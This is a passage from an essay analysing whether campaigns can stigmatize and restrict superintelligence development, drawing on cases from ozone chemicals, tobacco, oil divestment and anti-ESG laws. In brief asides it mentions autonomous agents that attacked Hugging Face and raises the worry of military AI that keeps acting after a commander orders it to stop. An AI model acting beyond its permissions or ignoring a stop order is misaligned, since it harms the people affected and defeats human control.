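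The second premise is probably true of most users, but these bystanders give campaigners a grievance much like the one against leaded petrol. Most of these harms have separate remedies, though, which is a problem for opponents of superintelligence. A government could outlaw deepfakes and make AI companies pay artists without stopping those companies from racing to build superintelligence.

### Restriction and cheap replacements

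A product's usefulness may do less to prevent stigma than to prevent laws restricting it. On this view, governments restrict a useful product once people can get the same benefit cheaply from something else, and its reputation matters much less. The lack of a good replacement can block a law. In 1991 an American appeals court struck down most of a federal asbestos ban, partly because regulators had not properly considered whether the replacements were also dangerous.

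The move away from chemicals that damaged the ozone layer is the most encouraging case for campaigners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Many Americans disapproved and stopped buying the sprays well before the government banned most of them in 1978. Switching was easy because roll-on deodorants were already on sale, worked just as well and cost no more.

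CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, before the main replacements were on sale, and have since phased out about 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals. The main new refrigerant cost several times as much per kilogram as the old one, but a household refrigerator needs a few hundred grams at most, so buyers barely noticed. The new refrigerant also traps more than 1,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut its use.

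Solar power has taken longer to replace fossil fuels, although it is now cheap. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, roughly a tenth of the 2010 price. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that more than 90% of that year's new large renewable projects supplied electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

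Batteries, which let solar plants supply power at night, have also become much cheaper. McKerracher, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. In the sunniest regions, round-the-clock power from solar plants with storage cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*.

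Battery pack prices rose 5% in 2026, only their second annual rise since 2010 (Joule Post, *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh*, 2026). Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to soaring demand for energy storage and to trade disruptions. Packs still cost 92% less than in 2010 after adjusting for inflation (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026).

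The divestment movement deserves little credit for cheap solar power. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, more than a decade before students asked universities to sell their oil shares, and Chinese factories later drove the cost down. But an older stigma, against nuclear power, helped bring about the German payments. The government that introduced them included the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, and also negotiated the end of nuclear power in Germany.

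Cheap replacements for fossil fuels made it easier for Britain to close its last coal power station in 2024, but they have not been enough to end fossil fuel production. Airlines, for example, have no comparably cheap substitute for jet fuel.

Cigarettes became stigmatized long before vaping was an alternative. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2006, around the time e-cigarettes first went on sale in the United States. Many smokers also wanted to quit, unlike most AI users, and could do so without a substitute.

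Vaping has since become a common replacement for smoking. In Britain in 2024, about 10% of adults vaped and 9% smoked. In clinical trials, about 8 to 11 of every 100 smokers who used nicotine e-cigarettes quit, compared with 6 of every 100 who used products such as patches or gum. But WHO (2025) warns that all nicotine products carry risks, including addiction, and that the level of risk will become clear only with time. Cigarette companies also sell e-cigarettes, so vaping gives them a new source of profit and a chance to look responsible.

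Campaigners can therefore stigmatize a product before a substitute exists, but governments won't take away something people rely on without a substitute or a believable promise of one. DuPont's example suggests that the threat of a law can help produce the substitute, provided companies know roughly how to make it.

### Condemning only superintelligence

AI campaigners can reply that people already have a substitute in today's chatbots and specialized systems, because the campaign needs to condemn only the attempt to build superintelligence. Polls suggest that many Americans would accept this distinction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes signers of the Future of Life Institute's statement as favouring controllable AI tools for problems in health, energy and education. One signer, the evangelical leader Johnnie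 Moore, wants to develop tools that help cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines".

The institute's executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has worked out this position in the most detail. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025) proposes to prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Companies could still build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these features, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else.

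In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by waiting to build superintelligence. Medical researchers with good tools could still make rapid progress, and developers could improve smaller models instead of building larger ones. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is much safer than rushing, because people could still build superintelligence once they knew how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

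Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to roughly 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the world's population. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. People who fear superintelligence will think a delay could easily do that, but those who consider the danger imaginary will expect only the additional deaths.

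A more practical objection is that useful AI and the pursuit of superintelligence share staff, chips and research. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. The company also builds Gemini, one of the leading general-purpose models. Campaigners who wanted to praise AlphaFold while condemning Gemini's successors would be condemning the company that made AlphaFold.

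Stigma may also be hard to confine. If Miller is right that disgrace spreads by association, people who condemn superintelligence may come to despise the same companies' chatbots, or people who like the chatbots may defend the companies.

British law on human cloning shows that a narrow prohibition can work even when the permitted and forbidden activities share methods. In 2001 Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. Scientists can still get a licence to create such embryos for research. The early steps are the same, but anyone can recognize the forbidden act. Drunk driving is similarly easy to tell apart from drinking wine at dinner, whereas AI training has no equally obvious line between what to permit and what to forbid.

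Today's models may also fail Aguirre's criteria. He described people as closely involved in what most AI systems did, but he was writing about systems that mainly answered questions. In 2026 general-purpose models often work as agents and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were autonomous enough to cause serious trouble without being superintelligent. Campaigners who offer existing models as the substitute will therefore have to take some popular products away if they apply the criteria strictly.

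### The benefits of the next model

Each stronger model has so far done useful things that earlier ones could not. The best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, when Epoch AI released that tier in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). If companies had stopped at the models of July 2025, mathematicians would probably still lack many of this year's proofs.

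This makes a halt harder to defend than a smoking ban. The next AI model might help cure a disease, which nobody expects of next year's cigarettes. Campaigners can answer that society already accepts such delays, since patients wait years while regulators test new drugs. But the comparison helps them only if the halt has an end. A successful drug eventually reaches patients, whereas nobody knows how long scientists will need to make superintelligence safe.

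### Falling prices without a stronger frontier

If frontier AI development halted, people could still gain a great deal from AI, because existing abilities keep getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

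The price decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a lower overall estimate, of 5- to 10-fold a year. But even a 5-fold annual decline would cut the price of a $100 job to $20 after one year and $4 after two. A school or clinic that can't afford today's best model might soon be able to use an equally good one every day.

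Benchmarks overstate the savings on real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the results, and those costs probably fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, suggested that AI is cheap partly because investors cover the companies' losses. If investors stopped doing so when the companies gave up on superintelligence, prices could jump, but the effect would probably be temporary. If companies were selling AI at half its true cost, ending the subsidy would double the price. With prices falling 5-fold a year, they would be back to their earlier level in about five months.

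More importantly, prices have fallen while companies were also building stronger models. GPT-5.6 Luna was a new model, and developers often train small, cheap models on the output of larger ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would cap training and restrict research, could therefore stop much of the fall in prices as well as the race to build stronger models. Better chips and more efficient software for running existing models would still bring some savings. A looser rule that let companies train cheaper models, as long as they were no more capable than today's, would allow prices to fall further, but it would also allow much of the research that makes superintelligence easier to build.

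Even if every AI company closed, anyone with a good home computer could keep using a fairly recent open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

Lower prices can't help if no existing model can solve a problem, such as designing a particular drug. For many everyday purposes, however, the models are already capable enough, and the benefit depends more on how people use them. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions with the AI tutor, and their pupils gained a great deal. In Tennessee, students seldom used the tutor, and a more capable one would probably have gone unused too.

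## Governments that depend on the industry

Governments may protect an unpopular industry because they depend on it for revenue, jobs, growth, or strategic power over rivals. A government can replace lost revenue with another tax and compensate workers who lose their jobs, but it can't make up for losing a war with money. China depends on tobacco mainly for revenue, Norway depends on oil for revenue and jobs, and the United States depends on AI mostly for growth and strategic power.

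### China's tobacco monopoly

China Tobacco, a state company, makes almost every cigarette smoked in China and nearly half of those smoked in the world. It shares its leaders, staff and headquarters with the agency that regulates it, according to The Examination's *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*. It paid the central government 1.44 trillion yuan ($213 billion) in profits and taxes in 2022, about 7% of government revenue and almost as much as the defence budget.

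The profits and taxes of China's tobacco industry reached a record 1.65 trillion yuan in 2025, Ma reports in *China has the world’s largest smoking population. Is it harming the economy?* That equals about 7.6% of the general budget revenue given in MNI's *China Sees Less Fiscal Revenue In 2025*. The government also depends more on tobacco as its income from land sales declines, according to APARC's *Matthew Kohrman Quoted in the New York Times on Rising Cigarette Consumption*.

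China joined the WHO's tobacco treaty, but tobacco executives sat in its delegation. They later took credit for weakening the official Chinese translation, which uses "should" where the English text uses "shall" in requiring countries to ban indoor smoking. In August 2020 the head of China Tobacco visited the leaders of Chongqing, a municipality of 32 million people. The next month Chongqing adopted a smoking law that let restaurants, hotels and bars keep smoking areas. China never passed a national indoor ban. From 2000 to 2020, the share of adults who use tobacco fell from 34% to 23% worldwide, but only from 27% to 26% in China.

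Researchers at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, gave the reason in a report around 2013: "the huge tobacco tax revenue makes it difficult for the government to let go". They had no obvious motive to exaggerate the government's dependence on the revenue. Custom also matters, since Chinese hosts give cigarettes at weddings and executives exchange them over deals. The researchers also called tobacco a "poisonous product" and recommended ending the monopoly. It survived, so condemnation from inside the ruling party was not enough to overcome the government's need for money.

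### American states that borrowed against cigarettes

American states don't own cigarette makers, but the 1998 settlement gave them payments that shrink when people smoke less. Many states wanted the money sooner, so they sold bonds to be repaid from future payments. About $36 billion of these bonds were outstanding in 2014, and the states had pledged at least a third of their settlement income to investors, according to ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt*.

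The states' new interest became obvious in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond as security, which it said would bankrupt it. Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds* reports that investors grew wary and Virginia cancelled a $767 million sale of tobacco bonds. Then 37 states and territories asked the judge to reduce the security, and he halved it. States that had sued Philip Morris for making their citizens ill were now trying to keep it solvent. One anti-smoking official in Ohio defended them, partly because a bankrupt company might escape the marketing limits in the settlement.

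In *Sin Taxes* (2011), the legal scholar Andrew Haile argues that a state which relies on such money to fund essential services acquires an interest in keeping sales up. According to Cain (2017), in *U.S. State Tobacco Settlement Revenue Securitizations*, Haile has also suggested that selling the payments to bondholders could reduce the conflict, because the bondholders then lose money if people quit. But Cain cites a 2013 study in which states that sold bonds spent less on anti-smoking programmes. *Tobacco Cessation Quitline Spending in 2005 and 2006* found the same for telephone helplines. The bonds may not have caused the low spending, however, since states that are short of money might both borrow and cut programmes.

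States continued to restrict smoking despite their financial interest in the industry. Cigarette sales fell by 3% to 3.5% a year, almost twice as fast as forecasters for the tobacco bonds had assumed, largely because of smoking bans and higher taxes. These measures helped make state and local governments' own tobacco bonds riskier. In 2014 the rating agency Moody's expected up to 80% of the tobacco bonds it tracked to default, ProPublica reported.

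### Taxes that raise money while cutting smoking

Treasuries accepted cigarette taxes because most smokers keep buying when the price rises. A 10% price increase cuts consumption by about 4% in rich countries and 5% to 8% in poorer ones, according to WHO research cited in Caixin's *China Urged to Raise Tobacco Taxes as Health Costs Outpace Industry Revenue* (2026).

A government can raise tobacco taxes and collect more revenue even as sales fall. Suppose a country sells 100 million packets of cigarettes a year at $5 each, including $2 of tax, so the treasury collects $200 million. If the government raises the tax by 50 cents and the companies pass that on, the price rises by 10% and sales fall to about 96 million packets. The treasury now collects $2.50 on each packet, or about $240 million. Even if sales fell by 8%, it would collect $230 million. Nearly 140 countries raised tobacco taxes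 between 2012 and 2022, according to PAHO's *WHO launches bold push to raise health taxes*.

China raised its wholesale tax on cigarettes in 2015. In the first month, wholesale cigarette sales fell by 15.9% while revenue from the tax rose by 4 billion yuan. Annual cigarette consumption then fell for the first time in nearly two decades, but China has not raised the tax since.

In the Philippines, reformers presented a 2012 tax law on tobacco and alcohol as a way to pay for universal health care, according to Harvard Ministerial Leadership's *Expanding Health Insurance Coverage in the Philippines*. The taxes brought in an extra $3.9 billion in three years and tripled the health department's budget, according to World Bank figures in SEATCA's *World Bank cites success of PH sin tax reform*. Smoking among people aged 15 or over fell from 28.3% in 2009 to 19.5% in 2021.

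Eventually the revenue declines too. Cigarettes provided 6.3% of Philippine tax revenue in 2021 but only 3.2% in 2024, and some legislators responded with a bill to slow the yearly tax increases. Economics for Health's *Tobacco tax increases in the Philippines* (2025) disputes their reasoning and attributes part of the fall to poor tax collection and to companies raising their own prices. Still, a health service that depends on cigarette taxes can lose funding when people stop smoking. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Sin Taxes Healthy for State Budgets* (2018) reports that tobacco tax revenue in the United States has fallen, adjusted for inflation, despite frequent rate increases.

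Treasuries also had to pay for treating smokers. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* puts the cost of smoking-related health care in the United States at about $96 billion a year in 2001–2004, and the states paid part of it through Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Chinese researchers estimate that smoking cost their country 2.43 trillion yuan in 2020, compared with the 1.52 trillion the industry brings in. But much of that cost is lost work, which a finance ministry may not notice.

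Smoking might even help a government's budget, because people who die early collect less in pensions. Philip Morris commissioned a study of the Czech Republic that counted these savings and concluded that smoking saved the government money on balance. When the study became public in 2001, the outcry forced the company to apologize. Health costs were a strong argument for restricting smoking partly because no politician could respond that early deaths save money.

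### Norway's oil

Oil and gas make up about a fifth of Norway's economy and more than half of its exports, and they support roughly 200,000 jobs. The state taxes oil and gas companies' profits at 78% and owns two-thirds of the largest, Equinor. The state puts its oil income into a national investment fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Norway's public finances could therefore withstand the end of oil production better than those of almost any other producer.

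In 2015 Norway's parliament told the country's sovereign wealth fund to sell its shares in companies that rely heavily on coal. In 2019 it agreed that the fund should also sell its shares in companies that specialize in finding and producing oil and gas, but the fund kept its shares in larger companies such as Shell and BP. The finance ministry said it wanted to protect the country's wealth from a lasting fall in the oil price. Norway's own offshore oil already exposed it to that risk. Norway went on awarding drilling licences, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 it became the European Union's largest supplier of gas.

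The fund had sold its tobacco shares in 2010, and that time it gave ethical reasons. Norway had almost no tobacco industry to protect. Denmark stopped offering new oil and gas licences in 2020 and will end production by 2050, but it acted after its output had already fallen by more than half. Both countries found it easier to condemn an industry they didn't need. Even with its savings, Norway still has jobs that depend on oil and gas and allies who want the gas, so replacing the revenue doesn't end a government's dependence.

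### AI's part in American growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with business investment rising at a 12.7% rate and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). An August estimate attributed about a third of growth to AI (PYMNTS, *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, 2026).

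These estimates probably exaggerate what the country would lose if companies stopped building. Economic output counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports, and American companies import many of their chips and computers. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

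The economist Dean Baker adds in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) that AI is taking construction workers and equipment from other projects. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. A slower AI boom would free some of those workers for other construction.

Baker also sees a danger in slowing down. He thinks rising share prices have driven much of the growth in consumer spending, which leaves the economy vulnerable to a collapse in AI shares. A government that relies on tobacco can plan for its revenue to shrink by a few percent a year. But AI investment depends on what companies expect from future models, so a credible ban could cut it within months.

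Politicians have an interest in avoiding that. A few days before the midterm elections, President Trump highlighted the third-quarter figures on the way to a rally and said the country was doing "unbelievably well" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). But AI companies are a less secure source of support than oil companies in Norway. OpenAI and Anthropic have made heavy losses, so they pay little tax on profits, and a finished data centre employs few people.

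### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's strategic dependence on the AI industry has not stopped it from attacking an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. In March 2026, after months of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Trump also banned federal agencies from using its products.

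The courts disagreed on whether this was legal. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

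The designation itself stigmatizes Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result. But the Pentagon condemned Anthropic for having too many limits, the opposite of the campaigners' complaint about AI companies. A company that loses contracts because it won't build autonomous weapons looks less reckless, so the dispute probably weakens the campaigners' case against Anthropic. It may strengthen their case against the industry as a whole, because developers that accept the Pentagon's terms invite comparison with the arms makers of the 1930s, and those that refuse have learned that caution loses them money.

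### Control over new models

The government has also intervened in the release of new models. A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" under which officials can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

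Officials removed two leading models from the market without a new law, which helps campaigners because it disproves the claim that governments can't stop frontier developers. It also supports the view that AI is too dangerous for companies to release as they please. But a model that comes back after an official review may seem safer than it did before. That reassurance would be better founded if the public knew what the officials had checked. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information.

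Trump himself has shown little sign of a settled AI policy. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026) and announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", three weeks later. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Public concern may have softened his tone for a while, but he made even his mildest statement conditional on the race with China.

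China is trying hard to catch up, although its best models remain some months behind. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Chinese government is paying to close the gap through a semiconductor fund to which China Tobacco is a major contributor.

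### When restraint would pay

Tobacco taxes suggest one way to give governments a financial interest in restricting AI. If a government taxed the use of existing models and banned the training of stronger ones, the revenue would continue after the ban. The government would then have a reason to encourage AI use, just as some states came to want cigarette sales for the revenue. That would worry critics of chatbots, but it matters less to campaigners who think the danger lies in future models.

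Finance ministries could also start counting the potential cost of an AI disaster. If Anthropic is right that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, governments would have to pay for much of the damage. Governments already restrict how much risk banks can take, partly because taxpayers have had to rescue some of them. The weakness of this argument is that the cost of a disaster appears in no budget until it happens, while AI investment improves this quarter's growth figures.

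A military has a different reason for restraint. It needs weapons it can control. Katsas worried that AI might stop when a commander needs it, but AI that continues after a commander orders it to stop could be worse. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might help poorer enemies. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

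American and Chinese commanders would therefore need to believe that superintelligence would escape their own control as well as the enemy's, and each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped developing it. Moral disgust might help politicians accept an agreement to stop, but it is unlikely to persuade a general who expects superintelligence to win wars. It is still unclear what evidence, short of an accident with a military system, would change that general's mind.

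## Anti-ESG laws and other industry counter-campaigns

Governments and companies that want to protect an industry can also attack the campaign against it, which sociologists call counter-mobilization. The target has little reason to respond until the campaign starts losing it money or votes. It then has a reason to organize, find allies and attack whatever tactic is working. Allies of the oil industry did this to investors who avoided fossil fuels, and parts of the AI industry are now doing it to politicians who write safety laws.

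Tobacco companies tried counter-campaigns first, with poor results. In 1993 Philip Morris paid a public relations firm to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which fought smoking bans in the name of ordinary smokers. Recruiters signed people up in bars, and the group eventually claimed three million members. But most smokers wanted to quit, and few people will campaign for a habit they hope to give up. In 1994 Philip Morris also sponsored a California ballot measure that looked like a strict smoking law but would have overridden tougher local ones. Opponents publicized who had paid for it, and about 70% of voters rejected it.

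### Texas's law against boycotting oil

The fossil fuel industry found stronger allies in state governments. By 2021 many banks and fund managers used ESG criteria (environmental, social and governance standards for investing and lending), and some had limited their dealings with oil, gas or coal companies. In June 2021 the legislature of Texas, the largest oil-producing state, passed Senate Bill 13, which some lawmakers summed up as "boycott Texas, and we'll boycott you".

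The law forbids six state investment funds, including the teachers' pension fund, to invest in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies. A company counts as boycotting if it refuses to deal with a fossil fuel business, or takes "any action" intended to penalize one, without an ordinary business purpose. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), describes how the state enforces this:

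1. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, draws up a blacklist from public information and may ask companies to confirm in writing that they don't boycott. The law presumes that a company is boycotting if it fails to provide this confirmation within 60 days.
2. The state funds warn each listed company, which has 90 days to change its ways.
3. If it doesn't, the funds must sell its shares, unless selling would probably lose them money.

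Under a separate rule, companies with ten or more full-time employees must promise not to boycott fossil fuels while they hold a state or local government contract worth more than $100,000.

Texas blacklisted firms for divesting from fossil fuels. Its teachers' fund and school endowment withdrew billions of dollars from those firms, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and the list grew to more than 300 companies. Texas removed BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, from the list in June 2025 after it left two major climate initiatives.

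### The court rulings

In 2024 the American Sustainable Business Council, which says it represents more than 200,000 businesses, challenged the law. The state had blacklisted funds from two of the council's members, Etho Capital and Sphere. Etho had also joined a climate strike in 2019, and Sphere had taken part in an online "march to retire Big Oil" in 2024.

Judge Alan Albright struck the law down in February 2026. He ruled that "any action" intended to penalize oil companies could include constitutionally protected speech, such as a speech about the dangers of fossil fuels. He also found the law too vague. The comptroller had blacklisted companies that gave ordinary business reasons for their decisions, without explaining why he didn't believe them. The comptroller had also said companies could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing.

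On 29 May the Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce the law again during the state's appeal. Its one-sentence order in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026) gives no reasons. In a separate opinion, Judge James Ho argued that the law "is about spending, not speech". He reasoned that Texas can refuse to invest with firms that discriminate against oil companies, just as Congress can refuse money to colleges that discriminate. No other judge joined his opinion, but two judges appointed by Democratic presidents joined the order (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms*). Texas then resumed enforcement (Pierog, 2026, *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*). The appeal continued, with the business group's brief due on 2 July (Climate Litigation Database).

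Ho's argument works well for a firm that won't buy oil shares, but less well for one that could get off the state's list by leaving an association, because belonging to an association is not an investment decision.

### What the laws cost Texas towns

Texas passed a similar law, Senate Bill 19, to protect gun makers, and both laws took effect on 1 September 2021. Five of the largest underwriters of local government bonds then stopped working in the state: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity. They had handled about 35% of the debt that Texas governments issued. An underwriter buys a town's new bonds and resells them to investors, and towns pay less interest when more underwriters compete.

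Garrett and Ivanov (2023), in *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, estimated how much this cost. They compared towns that had relied on the five underwriters with towns that hadn't, since towns tend to stay with the same underwriters for years. Comparing interest rates before and after September 2021 wouldn't have been enough, because rates were changing everywhere. The school district in Mesquite, near Dallas, had used none of the five between 2007 and 2016, while the one in Pflugerville, near Austin, had historically relied on them for about 70% of its borrowing. If the laws raised borrowing costs, they should have raised them more in places like Pflugerville.

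From 2017 until the laws took effect, interest rates moved together in places that had used the five banks for more than half of their borrowing and in other places. Afterward, the places that had relied on the banks paid about 0.38 percentage points more interest than they otherwise would have, when the average rate was 2%. Garrett and Ivanov also used the same comparison in other states as a control, in case something else had hurt all the towns that relied on these banks, and their estimate was similar. Bond auctions in the affected places also attracted fewer bidders.

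To get a total, they calculated that the laws had raised the rate on the average dollar borrowed in Texas by 0.144 percentage points. State and local governments borrowed $31.8 billion in the first eight months, so the extra interest was about $46 million a year. Over the 11 years that investors would effectively hold the average bond, this comes to:

$31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 11 ≈ $504 million

If governments repaid every bond as early as they could, the average would be 6.2 years and the total $284 million.

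This is unusually good evidence, because the banks left suddenly and the towns had chosen them long before anyone proposed the laws. But it can't show how much of the cost came from the oil law. Garrett and Ivanov say that four of the banks seemed to be the target of the gun law in particular. The estimate also covers only eight months, and Citigroup was already trying to return.

Texas did not repeal the law despite its cost. Spread over roughly 30 million Texans, $46 million a year is about $1.50 each, and few of them would ever connect it with Senate Bill 13. Oil companies and their workers knew the law was meant to help them. By the time of the study, 16 other states had adopted or considered similar laws.

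### Antitrust and the climate alliances

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states led by Republicans sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three fund managers that own large stakes in most big American companies. The states alleged that the three had used their shares in competing coal companies to push all of them to produce less coal, and that this had raised electricity prices. The fund managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

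The suit challenged the main alternative to divestment, which is to keep the shares and vote them. Texas had already made it risky for fund managers to refuse to own coal companies, and was now suing fund managers for allegedly influencing the coal companies they owned.

Banks faced similar pressure over the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group the United Nations convened in 2021 whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Large British, Canadian and Swiss banks followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

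The state laws alone don't explain this. The American banks stayed in the alliance for more than three years after Texas passed its law, then left within about two months of Donald Trump's re-election. The election meant federal regulators would stop encouraging climate pledges and might investigate them. Energy prices had also changed what investors wanted. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, American energy shares rose by more than half while the overall market fell by almost a fifth, so funds that avoided oil did badly. In both 2023 and 2024, investors in states with and without anti-ESG laws took more money out of American sustainable funds than they put in.

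Legal threats probably still mattered. Texas's attorney general had been reviewing whether members of the alliance could underwrite public bonds, and he dropped his reviews of several banks after they left. The breakup of a similar alliance of insurers is better evidence, because it happened before the election, when Trump was out of office and oil prices were well below their 2022 peak. In March 2023 the German insurer Munich Re left, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general warned the remaining members that they might be breaking antitrust law, and many of the largest left within weeks.

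The attorneys general also targeted the campaigners' allies who were easiest to frighten off. An oil company under attack has to defend its whole business, but the banks and insurers that campaigners had recruited had little at stake and could leave an alliance and lose almost nothing.

### Efforts to override state AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have concentrated on the states, which have passed most of the country's AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

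Companies can fairly complain about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. A single national law could solve that problem and still be strict. But if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place, it deregulates the industry. Tobacco companies used the same tactic for the same reason. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, admitted in 1995 that "we could never win at the local level", where health campaigners were strongest, so the industry's first priority was to move the decision to a higher level of government.

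### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. One of the network's aims was to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

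Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake spends heavily against a few opponents so that other politicians fear becoming the next target. It also gives smaller sums to candidates bound to win, which makes its record look impressive. In 2026 it boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

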